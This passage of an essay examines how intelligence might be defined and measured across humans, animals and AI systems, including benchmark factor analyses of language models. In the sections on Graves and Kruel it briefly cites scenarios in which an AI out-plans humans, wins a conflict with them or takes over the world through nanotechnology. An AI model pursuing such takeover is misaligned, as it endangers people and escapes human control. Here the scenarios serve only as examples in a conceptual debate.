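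Goals are the harder part. Legg and Hutter treat the reward as part of the environment, so the weights also determine how much each goal counts. Physics determines how a ball flies, but not whether an agent should be rewarded for catching it or dodging it. Survival might serve as a goal that isn't peculiarly human, though Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

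Choosing goals requires judgment, and so far the judges have all been human. But a human judge doesn't have to favour human goals, and could, for example, give catching and dodging the same weight. Many comparisons also don't depend on the exact weights. In the example, A leads only if the weight of the first environment is more than 1.5 times that of the second plus 1.75 times that of the third. Someone who thinks the three environments are roughly equally important can therefore be confident that B is ahead.

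### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who co-founded MIRI, has a measure that applies to a single result and so doesn't need a list of environments. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, an essay from 2008, he ranks all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. He then asks what share of them are at least as good, by the agent's lights, as the one that actually happened. The smaller the share, the more the agent has achieved:

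optimisation power in bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the actual one)

An agent that gets the best of 1,024 possible outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power, because 2^10 is 1,024. An agent that only gets an outcome in the best quarter has exerted 2 bits.

Bits of optimisation alone do not measure intelligence. Suppose a lock has 1,024 combinations and only one opens it. Anyone patient enough to try them all can open it, which is 10 bits of optimisation without any thought. Yudkowsky therefore divides the bits by the resources the agent uses. Someone who needs all 1,024 tries gets about 0.01 bits per try, while a burglar who listens to the clicks and opens the lock on the fourth try gets 2.5. Yudkowsky also requires an intelligent agent to be able to optimise efficiently in many different domains, which again raises the question of which domains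 count.

Legg and Hutter think the definition of intelligence should not include resources. If we discovered a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence one gets from a given amount of computation, as an important but separate quantity. It may not matter much which of the two we call "intelligence" as long as we don't mix them up. Dividing by resources is difficult in practice because there are different kinds of resources. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people but far more money, so the ranking depends on which of the two we divide by.

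The number of bits also depends on how we count outcomes, which is the problem of weights again. Suppose an archer hits a bullseye whose radius is 1/32 of the target's. If we go by area, the bullseye is 1/1,024 of the target, and the shot scores 10 bits. If we go by distance from the centre, the bullseye covers 1/32 of the possible distances, and the same shot scores 5 bits.

We also have to know that the archer was aiming at the bullseye. If we infer what agents want from what they get, then every shot is perfect, and a stone that rolls into a ditch must have wanted to be there. So we need some evidence of a goal other than the outcome itself. For example, we can move the target and see whether the arrows follow it, or put an obstacle in the stone's way and see whether the stone goes around it. But we can only test for goals that occur to us. We are used to guessing what other people want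 and, to a lesser extent, what dogs want. If an agent's goals were very unlike ours, it might seem to us to be doing nothing in particular, however good it was at achieving them.

Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by supplying the goal themselves, as a reward. But they then have to assume that the agent cares about the reward. A bored person who ignores it will get a low score, however well she could have done if she had tried.

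### People and a simple program take the same test

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried out a practical test based on these ideas. They simplified a version that two of them had designed the year before and gave it to people and a computer program.

The player moves between squares on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, also move between the squares, each in a fixed, repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards on the squares it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, but the player has to work out which is which. The seven exercises took about 20 minutes altogether, and ranged from three squares and 20 moves in the first to nine squares and 80 moves in the last. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and a player who moved at random could expect an average of 0. A computer generated the layouts and patterns at random, with short patterns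 more likely than long ones.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers marked Good and Evil with neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones would have given people a hint that the program didn't get. They showed people a positive reward as an upward arrow in a green circle, so that nobody had to spend time interpreting numbers.

Twenty doctoral students and staff from a university department took the test, each with a different set of exercises. The program did the same 20 sets. It used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation and corrects the table after every move. People averaged a reward of 0.237 and the program 0.259. The difference was small compared with the spread of the scores and was not statistically significant. Both did worse on more complex patterns.

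Q-learning scored about as well as the staff of a university department, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider it very intelligent. They concluded that something was wrong with the test, which they thought was probably not general enough. They admitted that some features of the experiment had favoured the program. For instance, they had tried 400 combinations of settings for it beforehand and used the best, and they could wipe its memory between exercises, whereas people may have carried over expectations that no longer applied. But they doubted that a longer or harder test would help the humans, because people already found some of the complex patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with more moves.

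They thought the weighting of the environments was the most likely cause. If simple environments get most of the weight, the test consists mostly of simple patterns, with no other agents to interact with in interesting ways. The researchers wanted to give more weight to environments where an agent can build on what it has learned, deal with others, and get a response to its actions.

This is a reasonable suggestion, but although the test didn't mention humans, the researchers decided it had failed because it gave humans and Q-learning the same score, and they already believed that humans are more intelligent. If two unfamiliar programs had got the same score, nobody would have seen a problem. If the researchers then adjusted the weights until humans came out on top, they could hardly use the result as evidence that humans are intelligent.

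It is reasonable to start from a belief of this sort. The people who built the first thermometers presumably checked them against what felt hot or cold, and a thermometer that gave the same reading for ice and boiling water would have been useless. Thermometers later became reliable enough for people to trust them over their own sense of temperature. The belief about Q-learning also didn't depend on treating humans as the standard. The people who took the test could also hold a conversation, cook dinner and write a paper about intelligence tests, while a program that fills in a table of squares and rewards could do none of this, which is evidence of breadth that the test didn't measure.

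### Universal psychometrics

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggested that experiments like theirs might lead to a new discipline, "universal psychometrics", which would measure the abilities of people, animals and machines with tests that suit all of them. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the group, has done the most to develop it. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) argued that every test in use either lacked a basis in the theory of computation or did not work for all kinds of subject, and that most had both faults.

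One of their ideas is an adaptive test, in which the next environment is more complex if the subject does well and simpler if it does not, so that the test soon reaches a suitable level. This makes simple environments less dominant in the score. Another idea is to put other agents into the environment. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) had several learning programs compete and cooperate with others of different ability. They took the idea from the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", a proposal to give more weight to environments whose inhabitants have come through something like natural selection. These weights come from the living world rather than from humans.

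In *The Measure of All Minds* (2017), Hernández-Orallo moves further away from a single number by looking at how an agent's performance on a kind of task falls as the tasks get harder. In an ordinary IQ test, a question is hard if few people can answer it. Hernández-Orallo instead measures difficulty by how much computation it takes to find a good enough solution, so a task could be hard or easy even if nobody had ever tried it. This defines difficulty without reference to humans, which most tests don't do. This definition leaves open how many kinds of ability to measure and how to compare two agents with different strengths.

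### Carnap's criteria and Chen's comparison

So far there is more than one independent definition, and each has problems. It is not obvious how to choose between them, or even what would make one correct. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar situation with "probability" around 1950. He described the task as *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that serves the same purpose better. An explication can be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false.

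Carnap judged explications by four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, and its rules of use should be exact. It should be fruitful, by which he meant useful for stating general laws. It should also be simple, but simplicity matters only when the other criteria don't settle the choice. His example was the concept of fish, which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower one that excludes them. This departed from ordinary usage, but zoologists could say far more about the animals the new concept covers than about everything that lives in the sea.

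Pei Wang, whom Kruel interviewed, applied the four criteria to intelligence in 2019. In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Chen uses them to compare six types of definition. He wants a definition that can be used to compare humans with AI, and finds none of the six satisfactory.

| Intelligence as | In its favour, according to Chen | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Exact, and very useful in research on people | Leaves out infants and animals; a machine may have trained on similar questions |
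| Solving complex problems | Simple, and close to how AI researchers measure progress | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
| Maximising reward | Simple | Favours greed; human and machine rewards are hard to compare |
| Adapting to many environments | Simple, and popular with experts | Includes bacteria and viruses; nobody can test every environment |
| Learning efficiency | Easy to test, and encourages better designs | Children learn better than adults; assumes unlimited data and computing power |
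| Prediction | Simple and easy to test | Includes weather forecasting systems; doesn't explain why anyone acts on a prediction |

Chen puts Legg and Hutter's definition in the fourth group, together with Wang's. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. In a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers, 56% agreed with this definition, more than with any of the eight others. Wang's definition doesn't mention humans, but it makes limited resources part of intelligence, which Legg and Hutter call "either superfluous, or wrong". Even experts who agree on leaving humans out of the definition therefore disagree about what it should include.

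Some of Chen's objections are weaker than others. He says that under a definition based on reward, a child who eats a marshmallow at once counts as more intelligent than one who waits to get more. That is true only if we score each moment separately, but Legg and Hutter add up the reward over the whole interaction. In one of their examples, an agent at a playground slide has to give up a small reward for resting at the bottom in order to climb up and get a larger one for sliding down. Chen also worries that a good total might be luck. That is possible in a single environment but unlikely across a great many.

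Chen also seems to misread Chollet, who does not assume unlimited data. Chen objects that machines would count as far more intelligent than people because they can absorb hundreds of thousands of examples quickly. But Chollet divides by experience, so a system that needs that many examples gets a low score.

Chen's own proposal, the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He adds the second part because, if intelligence were just prediction, two people who both predict rain would be equally intelligent even if only one of them takes an umbrella. He also distinguishes spontaneous prediction, such as planning a route in your head, from reactive prediction, such as seeing that a car is about to hit you. He suspects that today's AI systems may have only the reactive kind.

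An advantage of the proposal is that it addresses how intelligence works, whereas Legg and Hutter look only at results. But its use of "benefit" raises difficulties that Chen found in other definitions. He rejects reward partly because a person may play a game for fun while a machine plays for points, so their scores aren't comparable. Benefits are no easier to compare. He also objects to defining intelligence as problem solving, because a person inside a powerful robot could solve more problems than the same person outside it without being any more intelligent. The same objection applies to benefit, since the person in the robot could also benefit more from the same predictions.

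Accuracy is also hard to measure, because we have to know which predictions count. A weather service predicts rain better than any individual but can't predict what a friend will say next. An overall score for prediction would have to weight different futures, just as Legg and Hutter have to weight different environments. As worded, Chen's definition also gives no way to compare an excellent forecaster who gains little from her forecasts with a mediocre one who gains a lot.

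Carnap's first criterion, similarity to ordinary usage, raises a more general difficulty. One of Chen's reasons for rejecting learning efficiency is that it would make AI far more intelligent than humans, contrary to what most people think. Like the researchers in Valencia, he treats a surprising result about humans as a fault in the definition. This is a bad rule for finding out how intelligent humans are, because it excludes any definition by which we do badly. Carnap himself allowed considerable differences from ordinary usage if the new concept was fruitful enough. Zoologists stopped classifying whales as fish, for example, although most people had thought they were. A measure of intelligence that ranked humans low might also be acceptable if it predicted something, such as how well agents cope with problems that were not in the test.

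Carnap concluded that people had been using "probability" for two different things, how strongly the evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may also turn out to name two concepts. Legg and Hutter measure how much an agent achieves, and Yudkowsky measures how much it achieves relative to the resources it uses. If these are separate concepts, humans could do well on one and badly on the other.

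## What "more intelligent than a human" can mean

People have used other living things as standards, most famously the horse, and have still rated them and built things that surpass them. This counts against the second premise of the argument, which is that nobody can rate humans if humans are the standard of intelligence.

### Horsepower and temperature

In the 1780s, James Watt wanted to tell mill owners how many horses one of his steam engines could replace. The usual story is that he studied a mill horse that walked around a circle with a radius of 12 feet 144 times an hour, pulling with a force of 180 pounds. At 2.4 circuits a minute, the horse covered about 181 feet a minute. Multiplying that by 180 pounds gives about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute, and Watt settled on 33,000, which makes one horsepower about 746 watts.

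A horse can briefly produce much more than one horsepower. In 1993 the biologists Stevenson and Wassersug estimated from measurements taken at the Iowa State Fair in the 1920s that a horse can peak at nearly 15 horsepower for a few seconds. An ordinary car engine delivers perhaps 150 horsepower, and the largest ship engines more than 100,000. So although the unit came from horses, we can use it to measure a horse's power, compare two horses, and say how much more powerful an engine is than either.

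This works because power can be defined without reference to horses. It is force times distance divided by time, and Watt could have measured it with a weight, a rope and a clock. The horse only supplied a convenient size for the unit. Someone who accepts the first premise will reply that we have no such independent definition of intelligence, only the human example.

Temperature is a closer comparison, because people built a scale for it before they had any independent standard. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells the history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). If we mark a mercury thermometer at 0 in melting ice and at 100 in boiling water, and divide the space between into equal steps, we assume that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. To check, we would have to measure the temperature in some other way, but every other thermometer depends on a similar assumption. When a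 mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer marked in the same way reads about 44, and one filled with water reads about 26.

In Chang's account, scientists made progress by using each standard to build a better one, which then corrected the earlier one. The first standard was the feeling of hot and cold, but lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has been in hot water and warm to a hand that has been in cold. A thermometer gives a single reading, so people had a reason to believe it over their hands. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault looked for a type of thermometer that gave the same readings from one instrument to the next. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin,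 defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without referring to any particular substance.

One early standard for temperature was the healthy human body, which Daniel Fahrenheit set at 96 degrees. Later thermometer makers fixed the scale by the freezing and boiling points of water instead, at 32 and 212 degrees. Measurements on the new scale corrected the value that had once defined a point on the old one, since a healthy body turned out to be closer to 98 degrees, varying between people and between morning and evening. Similarly, we could start with humans as our clearest case of intelligence, build tests from there, and end up with tests good enough to show that humans are less intelligent than we had assumed.

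But Regnault could make progress in measuring temperature because some thermometers agreed with each other. If intelligence tests built in different ways kept disagreeing about who was ahead, we would have no reason to think they all measured the same thing.

### The case against a ladder

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, argued in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not one thing that can be measured. He thinks people wrongly imagine it as a ladder, with animals below humans and AI about to climb past us. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No scientific evidence supports any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it does poorly at other mental tasks. Kelly expects AI to be similar. Aeroplanes fly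 with propellers and fixed wings, a method unknown in nature, and he thinks engineers will likewise invent ways of thinking that are different from ours rather than superior to them.

Kelly also argues that because engineering involves trade-offs, and no device can be best at everything, a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones. He predicts that AI systems will exceed us in many respects, but that no single one will be better than us at everything we do. He points out that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything they do physically.

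The rule about trade-offs is reasonable, but it compares a generalist with specialists of the same generation. A machine could surpass humans without beating the best specialised machines. A smartphone takes worse pictures than a professional's camera, yet it outdoes a cheap camera, a pocket calculator and a street atlas all at once. Kelly's prediction is also hard to square with his claim about meaning. A single machine that did everything we do, and did it better, would clearly prove him wrong, and it would be odd to insist that calling that machine smarter than us meant nothing.

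Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully for a similar view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but they reject combining results from different tasks into a single score. If somebody listed all the types of mental task, weighted each one, tested a system on them and calculated an overall intelligence of 3.56, they think there would always be another, about equally plausible model that gave a very different number. Using humans as the benchmark doesn't solve this, because it favours what our species is good at. Apes, they say, presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling", but nobody uses apes as the benchmark.

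Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning that its strengths and failures will not go together in the way we're used to. Their main example is software that labels pictures, which researchers can cause to give absurdly wrong labels by changing a picture in ways no person would notice. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggested that the software was responding consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this explanation to that of critics who took the errors as proof that the software had never learned the concepts. If they are right, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle reveals a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. So we should neither dismiss a system because of one ridiculous mistake nor credit it with broad ability because it did well on an IQ test.

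This is good advice about single tests, but the argument from arbitrary weights is weaker than it looks. The weights affect how two minds rank only when each is better at something. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If almost every plausible weighting of tasks gives the same order, that order is not arbitrary, even if the numbers are. Their view rules out giving every mind a score, but it still allows many comparisons.

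They also say that a single score loses a great deal of information *to the extent that* different abilities are only weakly correlated. We can measure how strong the correlations are.

### The general factor in people

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two things go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the correlations between tests are nearly all positive. He proposed that a single *general factor*, which he called *g*, accounted for these correlations.

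One way to calculate such a factor is to look for the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. Statisticians call this total the first principal component. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, its share of the differences is

(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*

The share is 2.6/5, or 52%, for five tests with a correlation of 0.4 between each pair. It would still be 20% if the tests were uncorrelated, because each would then account for a fifth of the differences.

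*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) opens with a review reporting that, in people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. David Krakauer, a complex systems researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, also cites a study in which test batteries that psychologists had designed independently gave general factors that correlated above 0.95. This is the kind of agreement Regnault wanted from thermometers, and it counts against simply denying that human abilities have anything in common.

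It does not show what the common thing is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that each test might draw on many small abilities, and that scores would correlate because the tests shared some of them. Another theory is that abilities help each other grow, as when reading improves a child's vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Krakauer therefore separates the well-established statistical pattern from the idea of a single cause in the brain, which is not well established. Vinding, in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* (2017), compares IQ to a country's gross domestic product. GDP is a single number that predicts a lot, but it results from countless different activities, and nobody thinks rich countries have more of some special substance.

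A factor that ranks people may also fail to rank them against anything else. Tall people tend to have both longer arms and longer legs, so we could extract a general factor of limb length from human measurements. But we couldn't use it to judge whether a gibbon, with its very long arms and short legs, is longer-limbed than we are, because the two lengths don't go together in gibbons as they do in us. Similarly, even with a perfect measure of *g* in people, we would not know how to score a machine with a superb memory and poor judgment.

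### The general factor in language models

Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI by treating language models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. Developers had not tested every model on every benchmark, so he had only 42% of the possible scores. Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores to compare every pair, and all 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82.

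Nineteen models had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the differences in their scores, far more than it does in people.

Part of this is an effect of time. If we tested children aged five to fifteen, shoe size would correlate with arithmetic scores, because older children have bigger feet and know more arithmetic. Later models are likewise better at nearly everything. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting the trend over time from each benchmark, and by looking separately at models released within a few months of each other.

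| Models | Number of models | Benchmarks | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, uncorrected | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| All, trend removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 4 | 64% |

This is the "rise and fall" of his title. In his account, all the companies at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so their models differed mainly in how far along they were. The companies then began to specialise, for instance in programming or long chains of reasoning, and their models had less in common.

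The general factor is well supported. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 58% or more of the differences only about one time in twenty, and it accounts for well over 58% in both real groups of seven. The fall is much less certain, because it rests on comparing seven models with seven others, and the 64% comes from only four models. With four models, the first component must account for at least a third of the differences whatever the scores are, and Krakauer says that no significance test is possible. No second factor passed his test in any group that was large enough, though he suspects that one has appeared, separating models that reason at length from those that recall a lot. What he calls "The Great Rotation" is a turn of 6.4 degrees in the direction of the general factor when he added one model, DeepSeek V3,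 which barely changes how the factor weights the benchmarks (the cosine of the angle is 0.994).

After removing the general factor, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concluded that models gain one ability at the expense of another, which would support Kelly on trade-offs, but most of this result follows from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the general factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average from its scores. What is left has to add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five equally weighted benchmarks and no trade-offs, the remaining correlations would average about −0.25, so Krakauer's average is not evidence of specialisation. Real specialisation could explain why some individual pairs are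 well away from this figure, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science at +0.59, and school arithmetic and graduate-level science at −0.80.

Krakauer's more cautious figures are consistent with a larger study he cites, in which Ilić and Gignac found in 2024 that a general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences among 591 models. So language models seem to differ along something like a single scale, at least on written tests. But they learn from much the same text, and their makers aim at the same well-known benchmarks. Either could produce the pattern without any shared ability.

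Krakauer's scale doesn't include humans. It runs from 0 for Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of his nineteen models, to 100 for o1-preview, the strongest. We could give a person the five tests and calculate a score, but most people would do badly at graduate-level science and competition mathematics, and their low scores wouldn't show that Llama 2 was better than they were at running a household. To compare a machine with a person, it helps to have a method that doesn't need a scale.

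### Dominance on a list of tasks

Dominance is such a method. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. No agent dominates another over all computable environments, but one may well do so on a list of tasks that somebody cares about. Here is an invented example.

| Task | Person | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs finished in a day | 4 | 6 | 8 |
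| Pages translated in an hour | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Faults found in 20 engines | 12 | 12 | 18 |
| Good meals out of 10 attempts | 8 | 9 | 2 |

X dominates the person, because it matches them on engines and does better on the other three tasks. This holds however we weigh proofs against meals, and even if the four tasks have nothing in common. Y is better than the person on three tasks but much worse at cooking, so neither dominates the other. Dominance doesn't rank X and Y either.

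If we insist on an overall score, we can divide each result by the person's, so that the person scores 1 on every task, and then take a weighted average.

| Weight on cooking (the rest shared equally) | Person | Machine X | Machine Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.23 | 1.04 |
| 70% | 1 | 1.19 | 0.73 |

Y ranks first, second or last depending on how much weight we give food. X beats the person every time, and would under any other weights that gave each task some importance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore right about Y but would be wrong if applied to X.

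A measure can go wrong by ignoring dominance. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose evaluating AI by its generality rather than by a hidden quantity called intelligence. They warn that averages can mislead, because of two systems with the same average, one may fail only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Like Hernández-Orallo, they look at how success falls as tasks get harder, and count a system as more general if its successes are less spread out along the scale of difficulty. But suppose one system solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder. The second dominates the first, yet by their formula it is only an eighth as general. They might reply that generality is different from ability, but then generality can't be all we want to know about a system.

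Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to dominance, since it requires an intellect to exceed human performance in nearly every field that matters. It needs no ladder, so most of Kelly's essay doesn't apply to it. Humans provide both the list of fields and the results to beat, but that doesn't prevent an intellect from meeting the definition. Strict dominance is fragile, because X no longer dominates if we add to the table the task of recognising the person's mother by her cough. The word "nearly" allows such exceptions, but then somebody has to judge which ones are unimportant, and that brings back a rough kind of weighting.

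Dominance may also be a stricter test than we need. Vinding notes that chimpanzees have better cognitive abilities than humans in some respects, so strictly speaking we do not dominate them. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another page from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that over thirty years humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees none. The comparison is meant to show that the fate of the planet depends on us and not on them. Beating us at some memory task would not protect a chimpanzee from people who wanted its forest. So a machine that was ahead of us at things like research, planning and persuasion could surpass us in every way that affected our future and still be bad at cooking.

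Vinding objects to crediting all of our advantage over other species to intelligence, since we also have hands, voices, an upright walk, and brains that can acquire culture. That is a fair point about why humans are ahead, but one species can still achieve far more than another without being better at everything.

### Doing without the word

If we can compare intelligence task by task, perhaps its definition was never very important. Writing for MIRI, Graves made this point in reply to Cegłowski's complaint about vague definitions. He said that replacing terms like "general intelligence" with paraphrases doesn't change the substance of the debate much. His own paraphrase goes roughly as follows. More working memory helps people with almost every demanding mental task, and so does faster thinking. Whatever makes us better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines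 must have evolved for quite different problems, and the brain doesn't have separate parts for marine engineering, particle physics and biochemistry. Such general abilities help with planning and invention, which help to win conflicts. Machines are easier to redesign than brains and much easier to enlarge, so a machine might come to plan and invent better than we do and win a conflict with us.

Graves refers readers to MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), which defends working with a term before anyone can define it exactly. In one of its examples, mathematicians used the square root of −1 for about two hundred years without knowing what it meant, because it shortened their work and gave correct results. This is encouraging, but mathematicians could check their results by other methods, which nobody can yet do for a forecast about superintelligence.

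The paraphrase seems to preserve the main argument, but it drops any claim about amounts of intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that someone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence needs a quantity to put on the vertical axis of the graph. Graves can say that machines might get better at inventing things, which we can measure by counting patents or timing how long a design takes, but he can't say that the machines will become a thousand times more intelligent.

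Without the word "intelligence", it also sounds less natural to assume that a machine that is brilliant at physics would be good at winning conflicts too. We have to claim that these abilities go together, and that could be false. Graves's evidence that they do comes from people and from comparing people with mice. Krakauer's data offer some support for the claim in language models, but none of his benchmarks tests strategy or negotiation.

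Kruel had raised a similar worry in *The Futility of Intelligence*, a parody of Yudkowsky's *The Futility of Emergence*, a 2007 essay on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky had complained that people say "Intelligence is an emergent phenomenon!" as if this explained intelligence. Kruel copied the essay's structure but made "intelligence" the target. He suggested taking a sentence in which an AI uses its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology and so takes over the world, and deleting the reference to intelligence. The AI then takes over the world by inventing nanotechnology, and Kruel thinks we have lost nothing. He also suggested replacing "intelligence" with "magic", and asked whether we now learned any less from the sentence. On this view, saying that a machine won because it was intelligent doesn't explain why it won.

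Kruel and Graves both recommend deleting the word, and both find that little changes. Kruel concludes that the word explained nothing, while Graves concludes that the argument never depended on it. Both can be right. Without the word, the sentence about nanotechnology still makes a claim that is true or false. But we would still want to know why we should expect the machine to succeed, and "because it is so intelligent" is not much of an answer unless we can say what else follows from its being so intelligent.

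A commenter called Yvain thought that more does follow. "The cheetah won because it was fast" implies that the cheetah didn't have a head start and that its rivals were trying. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" implies that he didn't win just because he had more soldiers, better weapons or a run of luck. It doesn't describe what went on in his brain, but we don't usually ask for that, just as we can explain the start of the First World War without mentioning the electrons in the assassin's head.

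Another commenter asked how we could tell intelligence from luck. Suppose a general wins four evenly matched battles in a row. An ordinary general would do this one time in sixteen. If a brilliant general always wins, and we thought beforehand that this one was equally likely to be brilliant or ordinary, the chance that he is brilliant is now 16/17, or 94%. But if only one general in a hundred is brilliant, the chance is about 14%. Since the victories alone don't settle the question, Yvain suggested also looking at other evidence, such as his skill at chess and war games and his marks at military college.

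This seems to be the right answer to Kruel's parody. A cheetah's speed can explain why it won a race because we can measure that speed without watching the race. Likewise, intelligence can explain a victory only if we have evidence of it from somewhere other than the victory. We often have such evidence for people, because different mental tests agree with each other and help to predict how well someone will do at a new job. For a machine, we would have to show afresh that success on some tasks predicts success on others it has not yet tried. If it does, "it won because it was intelligent" is a modest but real explanation, and it gives us a reason to expect that the machine will win at the next game too. If it doesn't, Kruel is right that "intelligent" explains no more than "magic" would.

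In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, from March 2012, Kruel granted that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power, but said the concept is too vague to use for estimating how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large the advantage would be. He compared the word to "tech" in *Star Trek* scripts. The writers would put "tech" wherever the plot needed a solution and leave the consultants to fill in something scientific later.

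The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers complaints of this sort by pointing out that a forest fire burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. This shows that an undefined thing can be dangerous, but Kruel was asking about size. A firefighter deciding which villages to evacuate needs to know about the wind and how dry the trees are, not just that the fire is real. Similarly, someone who has only heard that cheetahs are fast can sensibly bet on one against a dog, but needs to know its actual speed to tell whether it could catch a motorcycle.

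## How close humans come to the best possible performance

We also know the optimum on tasks other than noughts and crosses, and can grade people on them without defining intelligence. People come very close to the optimum on some of these tasks and nowhere near it on others.

### Combining sight and touch

Suppose you look at a raised bar while holding it between your finger and thumb. Your eyes and your hand each give you an estimate of its height, and both are slightly wrong. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and you have no other information, the most accurate way to combine the estimates is a weighted average that gives the more reliable sense more weight. With variance as the square of the standard deviation, the best weight for sight is

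variance of touch / (variance of sight + variance of touch)

and touch gets the rest.

In 2002 the vision scientists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks published an experiment on whether people give sight and touch the best weights when combining them. Four people, who did not know the experiment's purpose, judged which of two simulated bars was taller. They saw the bars as patterns of dots in three dimensions and felt them through devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. The standard bar was 55 mm tall. Using touch alone, people needed a difference of about 4.7 mm to answer correctly 84% of the time. Using sight alone, they needed about 2.2 mm when the picture was clear, but 11 mm when the researchers scattered the dots most. The best weight for sight is therefore about 82% with the clear picture and 15% with the worst one.

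People then used both senses at once, and the researchers made the two heights differ by up to 6 mm, which none of the participants noticed. If a bar is 58 mm tall to the eye and 52 mm to the hand, someone who uses the best weights will judge it to be about 57 mm with the clear picture and 53 mm with the worst one. People's judgments shifted much as the formula predicts. Their accuracy also came close to the predicted accuracy, which is always better than that of either sense alone. The quality of the picture changed at random from trial to trial and each bar appeared for only a second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second.

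Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, report that people holding a disk by its edge optimally combine two touch cues to judge its size. The cues are the distance between their fingers and the way the disk's curve presses into the skin.

But this is the best anyone could do with human eyes and hands. A carpenter with a ruler would measure the bar to within a millimetre. So people can make nearly perfect use of the information they have and still do much worse than something with better information.

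### Short routes through many points

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. There are 181,440 possible routes through 10 points and about 60 million billion through 20. In 1996 the psychologists James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave people problems of both sizes. People's routes were close to the best known ones and an order of magnitude better than those from three well-known rules of thumb. On average, they were also shorter than more than 99.9% of random routes.

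That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because with 20 points, a route could beat 99.9% of the others and there could still be about 60 trillion shorter ones. The length of people's routes is better evidence that they were good at the task.

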